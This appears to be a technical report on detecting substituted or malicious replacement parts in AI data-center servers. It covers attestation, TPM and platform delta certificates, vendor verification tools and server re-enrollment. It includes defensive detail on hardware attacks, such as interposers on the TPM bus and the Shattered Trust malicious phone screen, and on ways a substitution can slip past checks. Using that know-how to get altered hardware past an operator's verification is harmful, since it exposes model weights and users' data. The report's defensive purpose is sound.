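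The table also omits differences between models. According to NVIDIA's release notes, attestation on the ConnectX-7 works only on secure versions of the card with production certificates installed, so a replacement that looks identical may be unable to answer a challenge that the old card passed. Staff should treat such a card as a mismatch, even if the vendor confirms it is genuine, because the server would be harder to check afterwards.

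One card can also have more than one identity. The BlueField combines a network card with its own small computer and BMC, and NVIDIA lists separate roots of trust for the main card and the BMC. An operator that checks only one could miss a change to the other.

The Open Compute Project's specification names solid-state drives, network cards and storage controllers as parts that can attest. The operator decides whether to admit parts that can't. The specification also warns that a smart device might pose as a simpler one with unchangeable firmware. A sensible rule is that a part may skip attestation only if its exact model is on a list of parts that can't attest. Otherwise, a counterfeit without a key could get through by not responding.

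The effect of replacing a mainboard depends on how its TPM is attached. A soldered TPM is replaced along with the board, so the endorsement key changes. If the TPM is a plug-in module, a technician can move it to the new board, and the verifier will then find the old key on a mainboard it has never checked. The work order should record whether the key is expected to change. The endorsement key also matters for the server's parts list, because a platform certificate ties the two together (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024, *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology*).

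TPMs also have more than one relevant key. In the arrangement NVIDIA (2026) documents, the TPM's manufacturer certifies the endorsement key, which can only decrypt, and NVIDIA certifies a separate key that signs the attestation reports. An auditor who wants to know which TPM signed a report therefore has to confirm that both keys belong to the same chip.

The BMC often collects signed reports from the other parts. A faulty or malicious replacement BMC could block these reports, but it couldn't forge their signatures. On NVIDIA's switch trays, operators can request the certificates and signed measurements through the BMC's web interface, and they supply the random number themselves. Signatures don't protect the plain-text inventory, so staff should recheck it from another source after anyone replaces the BMC.

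Some checks depend on an external service. When a server has an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, Intel's attestation service can check the processor and forward the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. Intel says its service issues no result if NVIDIA's is unavailable, so an outage at NVIDIA could leave a correctly repaired server idle. An operator that can't tolerate this can run its own verifier, but must then keep the certificates and reference values up to date.

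### A genuine chip on an altered board

A valid signature shows that a genuine chip holds the key and took part in the exchange, but not that the board around the chip is unaltered. For example, independent shops repair GPUs component by component, which can change the board while leaving the original chip in place.

Some NVIDIA systems have companion chips that measure the BMC, the processor's boot firmware, the switch chips and a programmable logic chip. According to NVIDIA, each companion chip reports measurements of itself and of the component it protects. But the certificate identifies the companion. If a repairer replaced the BMC chip, left the companion in place and installed the same firmware, the report could look the same as before.

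TPMs have a similar weakness. A TPM signs the measurements it receives from the processor and doesn't inspect the server itself. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) warns that someone with physical access could interfere with the connection between the two chips. A genuine TPM might then sign false measurements. On some boards, other programmable chips already sit on that connection, so altered firmware in one of them could have the same effect as added hardware.

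The group proposes an authenticated session between the processor and the TPM, which would also produce evidence that a remote verifier can use to confirm that the two chips belong together. This would make it much harder to hide a change to the connection between them. But the guidance is a draft for public comment and is not yet intended for use in product design. It also doesn't cover attacks that involve opening a chip's package. Until products support the new scheme, mainboards that have left trusted custody still need physical inspection.

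Measuring more of the board would help. The Open Compute Project suggests that parts could include the factory serial numbers of their flash chips in their measurements, which would reveal a replaced chip. The ConnectX-9 already reports two fingerprints of its hardware configuration, and NVIDIA calls one of them "instance-based", so it probably differs from card to card. The published reference values include neither fingerprint, but an operator could record both during the bench test and compare them after the repair. But NVIDIA doesn't specify which components the fingerprints cover, so a match shouldn't replace an inspection of the board.

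A valid signature also doesn't show that the fitted part is the unit the vendor sent. NVIDIA's reference values come in files for particular products and firmware releases, as IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* shows, so every ConnectX-7 of the same version with the same approved firmware should match the same file. The verifier needs the individual card's certificate to identify it as the authorized replacement.

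### An experiment with phone screens

The clearest test of what a malicious replacement part can do comes from phones. In *Shattered Trust*, Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues (2018) imagined an honest technician who unknowingly fits a malicious screen and does nothing else to the phone, whose other hardware and software are all genuine. They asked whether a part with such a simple connection to the phone could still take control of it.

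They used a Huawei Nexus 6P running standard Android, reset to its factory state. They wired a small, cheap microcontroller into the connection between the genuine touchscreen and the phone, rather than manufacturing a malicious screen. The microcontroller could record the user's touches and send false ones. The phone accepted the false touches because its software treated the screen as a trusted internal part and made few checks on the data it sent.

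| Demonstration | Time | Screen dark? |
|---|---|---|
| Install an app | 21 seconds | Yes |
| Take a photo and email it | 14 seconds | Yes |
| Record the unlock pattern and send it out | 16 seconds | Yes |
| Replace a web address the user had typed | Under 1 second | No |
| Take full control of the phone | 65 seconds | Yes |

Only the last demonstration needed a flaw in the phone's software. The others used ordinary touches, so fixing the flaw would not have stopped them. Google rated the flaw critical after the researchers reported it. They also tried to attack an LG G Pad 7.0 tablet with a touchscreen controller from another maker, but only managed to crash it.

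The researchers used a laboratory rig with loose wires, and no repair shop took part. They argue that a factory or skilled workshop could shrink the electronics to fit inside a replacement screen. That is plausible given how small microcontrollers are, but they didn't try it. They estimate that about 400 million phones have replacement screens by applying a survey figure of roughly 20% to two billion phones. This indicates how many people trust such parts, but doesn't measure how many of the screens are malicious.

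Shwartz and colleagues propose protecting the phone with a small hardware firewall on its mainboard that monitors messages from the screen and blocks harmful ones. Replacing the screen would leave the firewall in place. They expect it to be quicker to introduce than cryptographic authentication because neither the processor nor the screen has to change. They do not report testing it. It could probably stop malformed messages, but false touches that look like a user's would be much harder to recognize.

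A signed identity alone might not have helped either. The screen in the experiment was genuine, so it could have passed an identity check before the added chip interfered with its messages. The phone would also have needed to authenticate those messages. SPDM offers secure sessions for this purpose, but they are optional and a buyer has to request them separately.

The experiment applies only partly to servers. Servers also contain internal parts that their software trusts, and power supplies and sensors often use the same simple type of connection as the phone's screen. But a touchscreen is unusually powerful because the phone treats every touch as a command from its owner, while a power supply can't approve a software installation. The closest server equivalent to the touchscreen is the BMC, through which administrators type commands and install firmware. That is a good reason to inspect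 replacement management modules as strictly as GPUs.

Network cards and GPUs are also more useful to an attacker than a phone screen, because they can often read and write the server's memory directly. Servers can restrict this access, and operators should make sure the restriction is on. Data centers also have supervised repairs, stock records and parts that can attest, all of which are rare in phone repair. The experiment is strong evidence that one bad part can compromise an otherwise genuine device, but a similar attack on a server would have to be demonstrated separately.

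### Pairing parts with machines

Some phone makers pair parts with individual phones. The phone stores the identity of its original part and restricts or rejects a replacement until someone with the right software approves it. Shwartz and colleagues mention the iPhone's "error 53", which some owners saw after a repair because an off-brand fingerprint sensor failed a validity check. They found such checks uncommon and said counterfeit parts usually went unnoticed.

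Pairing can block a part that has a valid maker's certificate. A phone paired with one particular screen will reject a different screen, even a genuine one. The same rule in a server would detect a used or stolen GPU with a valid signature.

Supporters of repair rights object that pairing gives the maker control over a product it has already sold. Owners may not be able to reuse a working part from a broken phone, and independent repairers depend on the maker's permission. Repairs can cost more, and usable parts end up as scrap. A data center would have the same problem if it wanted to move a GPU from a dead server to a healthy one after the warranty had expired. If the vendor refused, or its approval service shut down, both machines could stay out of use.

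Makers can reply that a fingerprint sensor guards everything on the phone, and that pairing protects owners from dangerous or stolen parts. These are good reasons to check a part's identity and tell the owner about a mismatch, but not to let only the maker approve the replacement. Letting the owner approve it is riskier on a phone than in a data center, because the person holding the phone may be a thief or a dishonest repairer. A data center can require approval from two employees who didn't fit the part.

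Some parts already support this kind of owner-controlled pairing. The Open Compute Project allows a part's owner to issue its own certificate for the device identity key, and the ConnectX-9 has slots for customers' certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's. An operator could install its certificate during the bench test and have the verifier check for it after the repair. The verifier would then detect a genuine card that had never passed through the operator's stockroom, because the card would lack that certificate.

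NVIDIA (2026) does not support customers' certificates on its companion chips, and parts without a key can't use them. Some parts have too little storage for two certificate chains. If the owner replaces the maker's chain on one of these, the part has to go back to the facility that provisioned it to have the original restored. Operators should avoid such parts or keep the maker's chain, because losing it would complicate a later return or resale.

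The operator also has to decide what happens when a check fails. Making the server unusable, as error 53 did to some phones, would turn every clerical mistake into an outage. It is enough to keep the server out of the cluster, with no access to model weights or passwords, while staff find out where the part came from. If the part is a legitimate spare that somebody forgot to register, they can approve it without opening the chassis again.

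## Updating the certificate that lists a server's parts

A certificate installed on one card can identify only that card, and most parts in an AI server have no key. For those parts, the operator needs a trustworthy record of what the machine should contain. A platform certificate is a signed list of the parts in one server, tied to that server's TPM, and software can compare it with the parts it finds. Every replacement makes the list wrong, so someone has to sign an amendment, and the check then accepts whatever parts that person listed.

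### What the certificate contains

Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines version 1.1 of the certificate format. Under this profile, the company that built the machine normally issues the certificate, and it should sign only once it is satisfied that the machine contains the TPM named in the certificate. The certificate gives the machine's manufacturer, model and version, and identifies the TPM by referring to the certificates for its endorsement keys. The machine's serial number is optional unless the customer wants to use the certificate to set up machines remotely. The certificate should remain valid for the machine's normal life.

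A thorough checking tool first verifies the issuer's signature. It then confirms that the right TPM is present, typically by encrypting a random secret so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it. This second check fails if someone has copied the certificate onto another server. If both checks pass, the tool scans the machine and compares each part with the list.

Each entry in the parts list must include the type of part, its manufacturer and its model. The issuer can choose whether to add a serial number, a revision, network addresses and a note that the part is field-replaceable, and whether to include a parts list at all. A platform certificate can therefore be valid but useless for detecting substitution. If the list omits serial numbers, the eight GPUs in a server have identical entries, and the tool cannot detect when one GPU replaces another of the same model. Purchase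 contracts should require a parts list with a serial number for every part that has one.

The Trusted Computing Group classes the parts list, including serial numbers, as properties "that are not security related", but Schiffman and Wiseman, in slides for the same organization, name detecting counterfeits and substitutions as a benefit of these certificates. The two positions are compatible because the issuer's signature prevents anyone from altering the list unnoticed, but the serial numbers that the tool reads from the machine are usually unsigned. So a mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but a match is much weaker evidence that the part is genuine.

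Version 1.1 also offers a stronger arrangement, in which a part's entry points to a separate platform certificate for that part. A GPU tray could have its own certificate listing the GPUs on it, and the server's certificate would refer to the tray's. The tool could then cryptographically verify the server's certificate, followed by the tray's. This works only if the makers of the parts issue such certificates.

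### Replacing one of eight GPUs

Suppose a server ships with eight GPUs of the same model, serial numbers 1001 to 1008, and its maker lists all eight in the platform certificate. A year later GPU 1003 fails, and a technician replaces it with GPU 2417, the unit named on the work order.

The next time the tool scans the server, it reports that GPU 1003 is missing and that GPU 2417 isn't on the list. The tool is working correctly, because the certificate describes the server as it left the factory. But it would report the same kind of mismatch if the technician had fitted a stolen or counterfeit GPU, so somebody has to check whether the replacement was legitimate.

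After staff confirm the replacement, an authorized signer issues a delta platform certificate, a signed amendment that refers to the original, or base, certificate and lists only the changes. Each changed entry is marked as added, modified or removed.

| Record | GPU serial numbers |
|---|---|
| Base certificate | 1001, 1002, 1003, 1004, 1005, 1006, 1007, 1008 |
| Scan after the repair | 1001, 1002, 2417, 1004, 1005, 1006, 1007, 1008 |
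| Delta certificate | 1003 removed, 2417 added |
| List that the tool now expects | 1001, 1002, 2417, 1004, 1005, 1006, 1007, 1008 |

The tool applies the delta to the base list, and the server passes. A "modified" entry could also record the replacement, but with eight similar GPUs it might not be clear which one had left the server. Using one "removed" entry and one "added" entry avoids that problem. Entries in version 1.1 have no field for the slot, so a technician who swapped two GPUs within the server would cause no mismatch. The order in the table is only for readability.

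If GPU 2417 later fails, the second delta refers to the first instead of the base. The tool needs every certificate in the chain, because a delta that removes GPU 2417 makes no sense without the delta that added it. These chains should stay short on most servers. A cluster of 12,500 servers that receives 3,000 to 8,000 new parts a year would average about one to three deltas per server over five years, if each part got its own delta. The few servers that break down repeatedly will have much longer chains.

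Taking the new serial number from the work order is much safer than taking it from a scan of the repaired server. Software drafts the delta from the work order before the repair and compares it with the scan afterwards, and the signer signs only if the two agree. Signing before the repair would be a mistake, because the technician might find that the new GPU is dead and use another. Scanning the repaired server and signing whatever differences the tool finds is easier, but if the technician had fitted GPU 2418 by mistake, the delta would list 2418 and the server would pass.

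Software can also search the current lists in certificates across the cluster for any serial number that appears in two servers, which points to a copied label, a copied stored number or a delta that nobody issued. The search should include removed parts too. If GPU 1003 went back to the vendor and then turns up in another server, it may be a legitimately refurbished unit, but staff should know that before they approve it.

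### When a delta is allowed

The Trusted Computing Group designed delta certificates mainly for changes made between the factory and the customer, and its 2020 rules list system integrators and resellers as the typical issuers. Under the same rules, a delta certificate can also record a repair, with some limits.

The issuer must verify that the delta adequately represents the changes and refers to the right earlier certificate. This only requires the issuer to describe the machine accurately, so a signer could comply by correctly recording the serial number of a counterfeit GPU. The operator therefore has to separately require the signer to compare the part with the work order.

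The change also must not invalidate the manufacturer's assertions about the server's trusted building block, the small group of components that start the boot measurements and connect them to the mainboard. Replacing a GPU or a memory module should rarely affect these assertions. Replacing the mainboard is harder to judge, even when the technician moves the old TPM to the new board, so staff should ask the server's maker before simply listing the new board in a delta.

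A delta certificate may not cover a replaced TPM. The Trusted Computing Group lists a new TPM, a new endorsement key and a reissued endorsement key certificate as reasons to revoke the base certificate. The base refers to the old TPM, so nothing would connect the old parts list to the new one. The server needs a new base certificate and re-enrollment with the verifier. Most of the parts will be unchanged, but the new issuer should check the whole list instead of copying it from the old certificate, because copying would carry any undetected substitution into the new base certificate.

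A delta must expire on the same date as its base, so an operator can't give a new part a certificate for a 30-day trial. To withdraw approval, the issuer must revoke the delta or somebody must issue another one. The field for the location of revocation information is optional, so operators should require it or keep their own list of revoked certificates in the verifier.

### What changed in 2026

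Version 2.1 of the format, which the Trusted Computing Group published in January 2026, allows any entity to issue a platform certificate, although the manufacturer usually still issues the first one. The verifier decides whether to trust the issuer according to a policy that the operator can supply. If the operator keeps a default policy, whoever set that default in effect decides who may approve replacement parts.

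Version 2.1 also lets the issuer record how it collected the data on each part. The issuer does this by naming a registry, a published set of rules for describing components. One registry uses the tables that a server's boot firmware compiles, another covers storage devices, and a third covers PCIe devices such as GPUs and network cards. Naming the registry should reduce false mismatches, which can occur when two tools read the same part in different ways and get differently formatted data. But it doesn't make the data more trustworthy. If a part reports a false serial number over PCIe, the certificate will include that number along with an accurate record of its source.

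A certificate can now be tied to a root of trust other than a TPM, such as a DICE key. GPU trays and similar parts usually have no TPM, so this could make it more practical to give them their own certificates.

The rule on replaced TPMs may also have changed, though the group's summary of version 2.1 doesn't mention it. *Profile Matrix*, the US National Security Agency's guide to its certificate tools, lists "rebase" as a certificate type in version 2.1, alongside base and delta. The guide doesn't define the term, but the name suggests a new starting point for a chain of certificates, which might suit a server with a new TPM. Until the server's maker confirms otherwise, it is safest to follow the 2020 rule and get a new base certificate.

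### Who should sign

A delta is evidence that a particular signer vouched for a change, not that the new part is sound. Its value depends on what the signer checked and how well they protect the signing key. After a repair, the signer is normally the server's vendor, the service contractor or the operator.

| Signer | What the signer can check | Result of carelessness | Result of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
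| Vendor | Its own sales, shipping and warranty records | The delta lists the part the vendor shipped, not the part in the server | An insider approves altered hardware for many customers |
| Service contractor | The part and the server, during the visit | The engineer signs whatever the scan finds | The person who swaps the part also approves it |
| Operator | The work order, stock record, bench test and scan | Staff approve mismatches in bulk to clear a backlog | An insider hides a swap from colleagues |

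The vendor seems a natural choice to prepare the delta because it issued the base certificate and can tell whether a serial number belongs to a part it made or sold, but it may not know where the part went. If the technician used a GPU from the spares pool and the vendor prepares the delta from its shipping record, it will certify the GPU it shipped instead of the one installed. The next scan should reveal the mistake unless someone has turned off the check.

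The contractor's engineer sees the part but is also the person best placed to substitute it, so a delta signed by the contractor alone gives the operator no independent check. Having the contractor's office sign the delta helps only if someone there compares it with a record that the engineer didn't create.

The operator has the most relevant records and the most to lose from a bad part, so it should normally sign its own deltas, with approval from two employees who didn't fit the part. The signing key should be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, and the technicians should have no access to it. Before it signs a delta, the operator can ask the vendor to confirm the serial number. The main disadvantage is at resale, when a buyer has no particular reason to trust the operator's signature and may want a new certificate from the manufacturer.

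Whoever signs the deltas, their number should match the number of repairs. Every week, software can compare the deltas issued with the work orders that record a new part. A delta with no work order means somebody changed a server, or its certificate, without permission. A work order with no delta may mean only that staff forgot to issue the delta, but in that case the server should be failing its check. If the server is passing, the check is turned off, the certificate has no serial number for that part, or the part never changed.

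Someone who stole the signing key could issue valid deltas for any server that trusts it. The key's owner would have to revoke everything signed since the theft. The Trusted Computing Group also lists revoking a base certificate or an earlier delta as a reason to revoke the deltas that build on it. If one contractor had signed every replacement in a large cluster for a year, staff might have 8,000 changes to recheck. Using a separate key for each site or each month would limit the damage, but there would be more keys to manage.

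### What server makers offer after a repair

Commercial services mostly only check whether the machine that arrived is the one that left the factory. They do this well enough to be worth using at delivery, but they can't be relied on to handle the first repair.

Dell's service, Secured Component Verification, has separate versions for servers and PCs. For a PowerEdge server, the factory signs a certificate that lists the components' identifiers. According to Dell's 2020 guide, the server's BMC stores the certificate, and the checking tool confirms that the BMC has the matching private key. The tool then reports which parts match the certificate and which don't. The guide excludes servers that a reseller has modified, along with "Part Replacement scenarios". Dell's *Secured Component Verification*, a 2023 guide that covers the PowerEdge R960, has the same exclusion. Dell's current product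 page still describes a check of "as-built" configurations on new servers.

Neither guide says that the tool stops working after a repair. The tool would presumably keep reporting the authorized replacement as a mismatch, and the operator would need its own record to explain the discrepancy. Replacing the mainboard could have a larger effect if the BMC is soldered to it, since the certificate and its private key would be removed along with the old board. Buyers of newer PowerEdge models should ask Dell whether it will issue an updated certificate after a warranty repair, and have the answer written into the contract.

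The terms for PCs are more explicit. Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification*, last updated in May 2026, warns that changing any internal component causes a certificate error and that the service doesn't support component changes. Dell asks customers to check for replaced parts before they report an error. The certificate is stored on the PC's drive, so a technician who replaces the drive may also remove the certificate. These terms don't apply to servers, but they matter for the laptops and workstations that administrators use to manage a cluster.

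Intel offers other computer makers a service called Transparent Supply Chain. According to Intel (2026), the factory records the components during manufacturing and sends the data to Intel, which signs it. The customer downloads the signed files and runs a tool that compares them with the machine. The check fails if a listed part has changed or is missing, but an additional part only triggers a warning. Staff should read the warnings as carefully as the failures, because an added part that nobody ordered may be more worrying than a replaced memory module.

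By default, the tool checks the processors, memory, internal drives, mainboard and TPM, but not the network cards or the integrated video controller. The documented list of settings has no separate entry for data-center GPUs. A server option adds data from the BMC and from the stored records of FRUs, but an operator would have to test whether that data covers the server's GPUs. Staff could do this by running the check, replacing one GPU with a known spare and running the check again. If the tool doesn't check the GPUs, it would pass the server in the eight-GPU example before the repair, after the repair and after a substitution.

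In the sample failure in Intel's documentation, the tool scanned ten components of a Lenovo machine and found newer boot firmware than the factory had recorded, although no part had been swapped. Administrators update firmware regularly, so an operator that compares servers only with the factory record will soon see failures across its servers. Staff will learn to ignore them and could then miss a substituted drive among the firmware changes. The operator should either record approved firmware updates as it records repairs or check firmware separately against the maker's reference values.

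HPE has a comparable product for its ProLiant servers, the Platform Certificate Verification Tool. For Lenovo, the public examples use Intel's service, and the example in the NIST project below is a laptop. A buyer of either company's servers should ask who issues a delta certificate after a warranty repair, and whether the company's tool will accept one signed by the customer. If it won't, the tool is useful only until the first part is replaced.

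Smaller builders can issue certificates too. Puget Systems' *Component Integrity Certificate* describes a service in which each computer gets its own certificate authority, the key that signs the parts list, so a stolen key would compromise the list for only one machine. But the customer has to obtain each machine's public certificate through a channel it trusts, because anyone who could replace both the list and the public certificate could make a false list pass. That is manageable for a few workstations, but a customer with 12,500 servers would have to obtain 12,500 certificates this way.

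### The NIST prototype

NIST began testing this approach with manufacturers several years ago and published the results in December 2022 in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022). The prototype combined commercial products with open-source tools. The partners included Dell, HPE, HP, Intel, Seagate, IBM and the NSA. The machines included two servers, a Dell PowerEdge R650 and an HPE ProLiant DL360 Gen10, and laptops from HP and Lenovo. Seagate contributed 18 TB drives that support drive authentication and firmware attestation.

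The project had three scenarios. In the first, a manufacturer creates a verifiable description of a machine and its parts. In the second, the customer checks a new machine against that description before accepting it. In the third, which is closest to a repair, the customer repeats the check while the machine is in use. The prototype also sent results to software for tracking assets and security incidents, so the people who handle other alarms could learn of a mismatch.

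Boyens and colleagues expected that the descriptions could come from manufacturers, from companies that assemble systems "and even information technology (IT) departments". That supports letting an operator sign its own certificates. The project is less useful for estimating how many substitutions such checks catch, because its executive summary gives no detection rate. The project shows that products from competing makers can support the same process, but none of the computers the partners supplied was an eight-GPU AI server, so an operator still has to test the process on its own servers, with its own spares.

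### Open tools from the NSA

The NSA publishes two free tools for organizations that want to handle platform certificates themselves. PACCOR creates the certificates, and HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up) checks them. The agency compares a platform certificate to "a birth certificate and history" for a device.

HIRS consists of a central server and a small program on each machine. The program reads the machine's hardware and firmware information and sends it to the server with the TPM's certificates, the platform certificates and the boot log. The server can verify that the endorsement key came from the TPM's manufacturer, compare the hardware with the makers, models and serial numbers in the platform certificate, and check the firmware against reference values. If the machine passes, the server issues its TPM a certificate that the machine can use to identify itself to other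 systems.

An administrator can turn each of these checks on or off, so a server can pass without anyone having compared its parts. An auditor should therefore ask to see the policy that was in force when the server passed. The program that reads the hardware runs on the machine under test, and an intruder who controlled that machine might be able to make it report the expected serial numbers. The operator should therefore compare some of the results with the BMC's inventory and with labels read during repairs.

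HIRS accepts both base and delta certificates, so staff could use it to run the whole eight-GPU example. But *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, the project's own documentation, describes it as a prototype for testing and development that is not intended for production. Dell nevertheless directs PC customers to HIRS in *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates*. An operator can reasonably use HIRS to test its certificates in a laboratory, but should take responsibility for maintaining the software before making thousands of servers depend on it.

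PACCOR can help collect a machine's component data before the data is signed. This saves a lot of typing, but it also makes it easy to sign whatever is in the machine without checking it. For a repaired server, staff should compare the collected data with the work order before signing.

They should also check what the collected data leaves out. NSA's *Tutorial* for the newer format describes a laptop with two example components, its boot firmware and a solid-state drive. The drive's entry contains manufacturer codes and a model number but no serial number. The example is meant to teach the format. If an operator copied it without adding serial numbers, a check against the certificate could detect a different model of drive but not a different drive of the same model.

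PACCOR uses the 2.1 format by default, while HIRS supports version 1.1 and its developers are still working on version 2.0. For now, certificates meant for use with both tools should be in the 1.1 format. NSA's *Which Spec Version?* warns that converting data from the newer format to an older one can lose information, so it is better to keep the original component data and generate each version from that. The older format also restricts the choice of signature. PACCOR's standard option for version 1.1 is RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. The options for version 2.1 include ML-DSA, which is designed to resist such computers and is therefore useful for a certificate that has to stay trustworthy for as long as the server is in use.

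## Re-enrolling a server after its processor, GPU or mainboard is replaced

A new mainboard, processor or GPU usually brings a new key for signing attestation reports, whereas a new memory module leaves the server's keys unchanged. The verifier has no record of the new key, so the server fails the check as an unknown machine would, even if its parts list is accurate. Before the server can rejoin the cluster, someone has to re-enroll it by registering the new key, and in doing so effectively decides whether the new part is the authorized one.

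How much of the identity changes depends on where the maker put the secrets.

| Part replaced | Effect on the server's identity |
|---|---|
| Mainboard with a soldered TPM | New endorsement key, and on servers with two Intel processors usually a new identity for Intel's attestation too |
| One of two Intel processors | Unchanged if staff use Intel's procedure for adding a processor, new if they reset the server |
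| The only Intel processor | New identity for Intel's attestation |
| AMD processor | New chip identifier and signing key |
| GPU | New certificate for that GPU, no change to the others |

### The order of work

Staff should suspend the server's old identity before the technician opens the chassis. The verifier then rejects the server's keys, and other systems reject its passwords and network certificates. Otherwise, a failed mainboard could start working again at a depot with its TPM intact and still be on the operator's list of trusted machines. Staff should suspend the identity rather than delete it because reseating the part may clear the fault. Once the old part has permanently left the server, staff delete its entry. They also need to save any recovery keys in advance, since the keys to the server's drives can be lost if the TPM fails.

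Staff should accept the new part's identity only if it matches evidence that existed before the technician had the part, such as a key fingerprint from the vendor or a certificate saved during the bench test. Software compares the key that signs the part's attestation report with the expected key. If staff copied the expected key from the repaired server instead, they would approve whatever part it contains, as they would by signing a parts list made from a scan of the server.

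The server then gets new secrets, including drive-encryption keys, a network certificate and credentials for the storage that holds model weights. Restoring the old ones is quicker, but anyone who extracted them from the failed board could keep using them. The system that issues the new secrets should release them only after the server passes attestation.

Workloads return to the server only after the post-repair stress tests and the identity check are complete. The stress tests can run on dummy data, so the server doesn't need access to model weights before then. If the identity check finds the wrong key, nobody has to work out what a suspicious part might have copied.

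### A mainboard with a new TPM

vCenter, which manages servers running VMware's virtual machine software, stores the endorsement key of each server's TPM in a database. After a mainboard replacement, the new TPM's key doesn't match the stored one, and vCenter raises an alarm. Broadcom, which owns VMware, explains in the support article *Alarm* that vCenter doesn't update the stored key automatically, so an administrator has to deal with the mismatch.

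The main remedy is to remove the server from vCenter's inventory and add it again. vCenter then saves the new endorsement key and attests the server with the new TPM. Lam (2023), in *Clearing TPM alarms after replacing TPM chip or resetting TPM keys*, gives a fuller sequence:

1. Remove the server from the inventory.
2. Obtain its 96-character recovery key, which unlocks its encrypted configuration.
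3. Add the recovery key to a startup file and restart the server.
4. Delete the key from the file and add the server back to the inventory.

The alarm may appear once more before it clears. One reader found that it kept returning after he deleted the recovery key from the file, and asked whether he could leave the key there. That would be a bad idea, because anyone who could read the file would have the key. Another reader commented that hardly anyone saves the recovery key before a failure, so most people have to reinstall the server.

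Removing a server is also slow if its drives belong to a shared storage pool, because the other servers may have to take over its data. One of Lam's readers complained that moving the data out and back takes a very long time when each server holds tens or hundreds of terabytes.

Administrators therefore have a strong incentive to ignore the alarm, which Broadcom lists as an option. A reset alarm comes back when the server reconnects or restarts, but acknowledging it mutes it permanently. The server keeps working, much as if it had never had a TPM, but vCenter can no longer guarantee that the server's software packages came from Broadcom. Secure Boot may still protect the server, although vCenter can't confirm it. Ignoring the alarm is a poor choice for an operator that relies on attestation, because the next mainboard replacement in that server might also go unnoticed.

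Several administrators asked Lam for something simpler. One suggested a prompt like the one in SSH, the standard remote-login tool, which warns that a server's key has changed and lets the user accept the new one. This would save hours of work, but people get used to such prompts and accept them without checking. A safer version would require the administrator to enter the fingerprint that the vendor sent, and would accept the new key only if its fingerprint matched. Neither Lam's steps nor Broadcom's include this check, so an operator has to do it separately before adding the server back.

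The same gap exists on NVIDIA's own AI servers. NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* covers the DGX H100 and H200, in which the TPM is a small, separately replaceable module. Staff disable encryption on the data drives if it is in use, shut the server down, replace the module, turn any disabled encryption back on and run a health check. The procedure has no step for recording the new endorsement key or comparing it with anything. It also leaves the drives without encryption protection while the server is open, so the escort should count them before and after the work.

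A factory certificate makes the check easier. On NVIDIA's switch trays, the certificate chain for the TPM's attestation key includes a certificate for the facility that set up the tray, so the verifier can confirm that a replacement tray came from NVIDIA before staff compare its individual key with the work order.

### Replacing an Intel processor

A server with two Intel processors can keep its identity when one of them is replaced. This applies to SGX, which isolates parts of a program from the rest of the server, and to TDX, which protects whole virtual machines and relies on the same certificates.

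When such a server first starts, its processors generate and share a set of random platform keys. Each processor encrypts a copy with a hardware key that only it has, and the boot firmware stores these copies in flash memory. The server also produces a manifest, signed by every processor, for Intel's registration service. The service checks that all the processors are genuine and compatible and that Intel hasn't revoked any of them. It can then issue certificates for the server as a whole. A server that fails registration can still run SGX programs, but it can't prove remotely that it is running them.

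Intel calls the procedure for a replaced processor Add Package. Suppose a technician has replaced one processor of two:

1. The boot firmware finds no valid copy of the platform keys for the new processor. It turns SGX off and writes a request that identifies the processor.
2. Software on the server sends the request to Intel's registration service.
3. The service looks up the processor's certificate, confirms that it is still valid and checks that the processor fits the existing platform.
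4. The service returns a signed membership certificate containing the new processor's public key.
5. The server restarts. The processors' built-in code verifies the membership certificate and a signature from the new processor, then gives it the platform keys.

The signature in the last step is essential. The boot firmware can't use the processor's private key, so the request in the first step doesn't prove that the processor is the one named in it.

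After the procedure, the server has the same platform keys as before. Its certificates come from those keys, so the server will probably look the same to a remote verifier. This is convenient for customers but makes substitution harder to detect. Intel has checked that the new processor is genuine and in good standing, but it cannot tell whether it is the one on the work order. An operator that monitors only the server's attestation could miss the change.

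Staff can instead make the server register as a new platform by doing a factory reset of SGX, which deletes the stored keys and has the server create new ones. Intel also provides a firmware setting that turns off Add Package, after which the server does this automatically whenever it detects a new processor. Each replacement then gives the server a new identity, which a verifier with a list of known servers will reject until someone approves it. But programs lose access to data encrypted with the old keys, so staff must move or back up that data first. The extra work seems worthwhile for servers that handle model weights.

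Moving the same processors between sockets, or removing one, does not change the platform keys. Replacing the mainboard normally gives the server a new identity even if both processors stay, because the encrypted copies of those keys were in the old board's flash memory. If the old board still works well enough, staff should do a factory reset before returning it. In a server with a single processor, the attestation keys come directly from that processor's hardware key, so replacing the processor always changes them.

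Intel requires a subscription key for an Add Package request but not for registering a new platform. The service returns separate errors for an invalid or revoked processor, an unrecognized processor, and an unrecognized platform. The last error may only mean that nobody completed the original registration. An unrecognized processor should go straight to quarantine.

When a server starts through TBOOT, a loader that measures the operating system before running it, the operating system can't exchange registration data with the boot firmware. Staff have to start the server without TBOOT, register it and then restart it normally. Until that restart, the server runs without one of its usual protections, which is another reason to keep it isolated.

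### AMD processors

AMD's server processors sign attestation reports for protected virtual machines with a key that each chip derives from its own secret and its firmware versions. The report normally includes the chip's identifier, which the verifier uses to get the matching certificate from AMD. A replacement processor has a different identifier and key. A firmware update changes the key but not the identifier, so the identifier is better for listing enrolled processors.

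Two settings can hide a processor replacement by stopping the verifier from telling one processor from another. Cloud providers can use a signing key that AMD issues to the provider instead of one tied to the chip, and an operator can set the firmware to leave the chip identifier out of reports. Both settings have legitimate uses, such as moving customers' virtual machines between servers. In a server with two processors, staff should test whether replacing either one changes the report, and record both identifiers during the bench test.

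AMD processors can cause a different problem during repairs. With a feature called Platform Secure Boot, a server maker can permanently set fuses inside the processor so that it starts only with firmware signed by that maker. A processor from one maker's server may then fail to start in another's and appear faulty, even though it is genuine and still works in a compatible server from the first maker.

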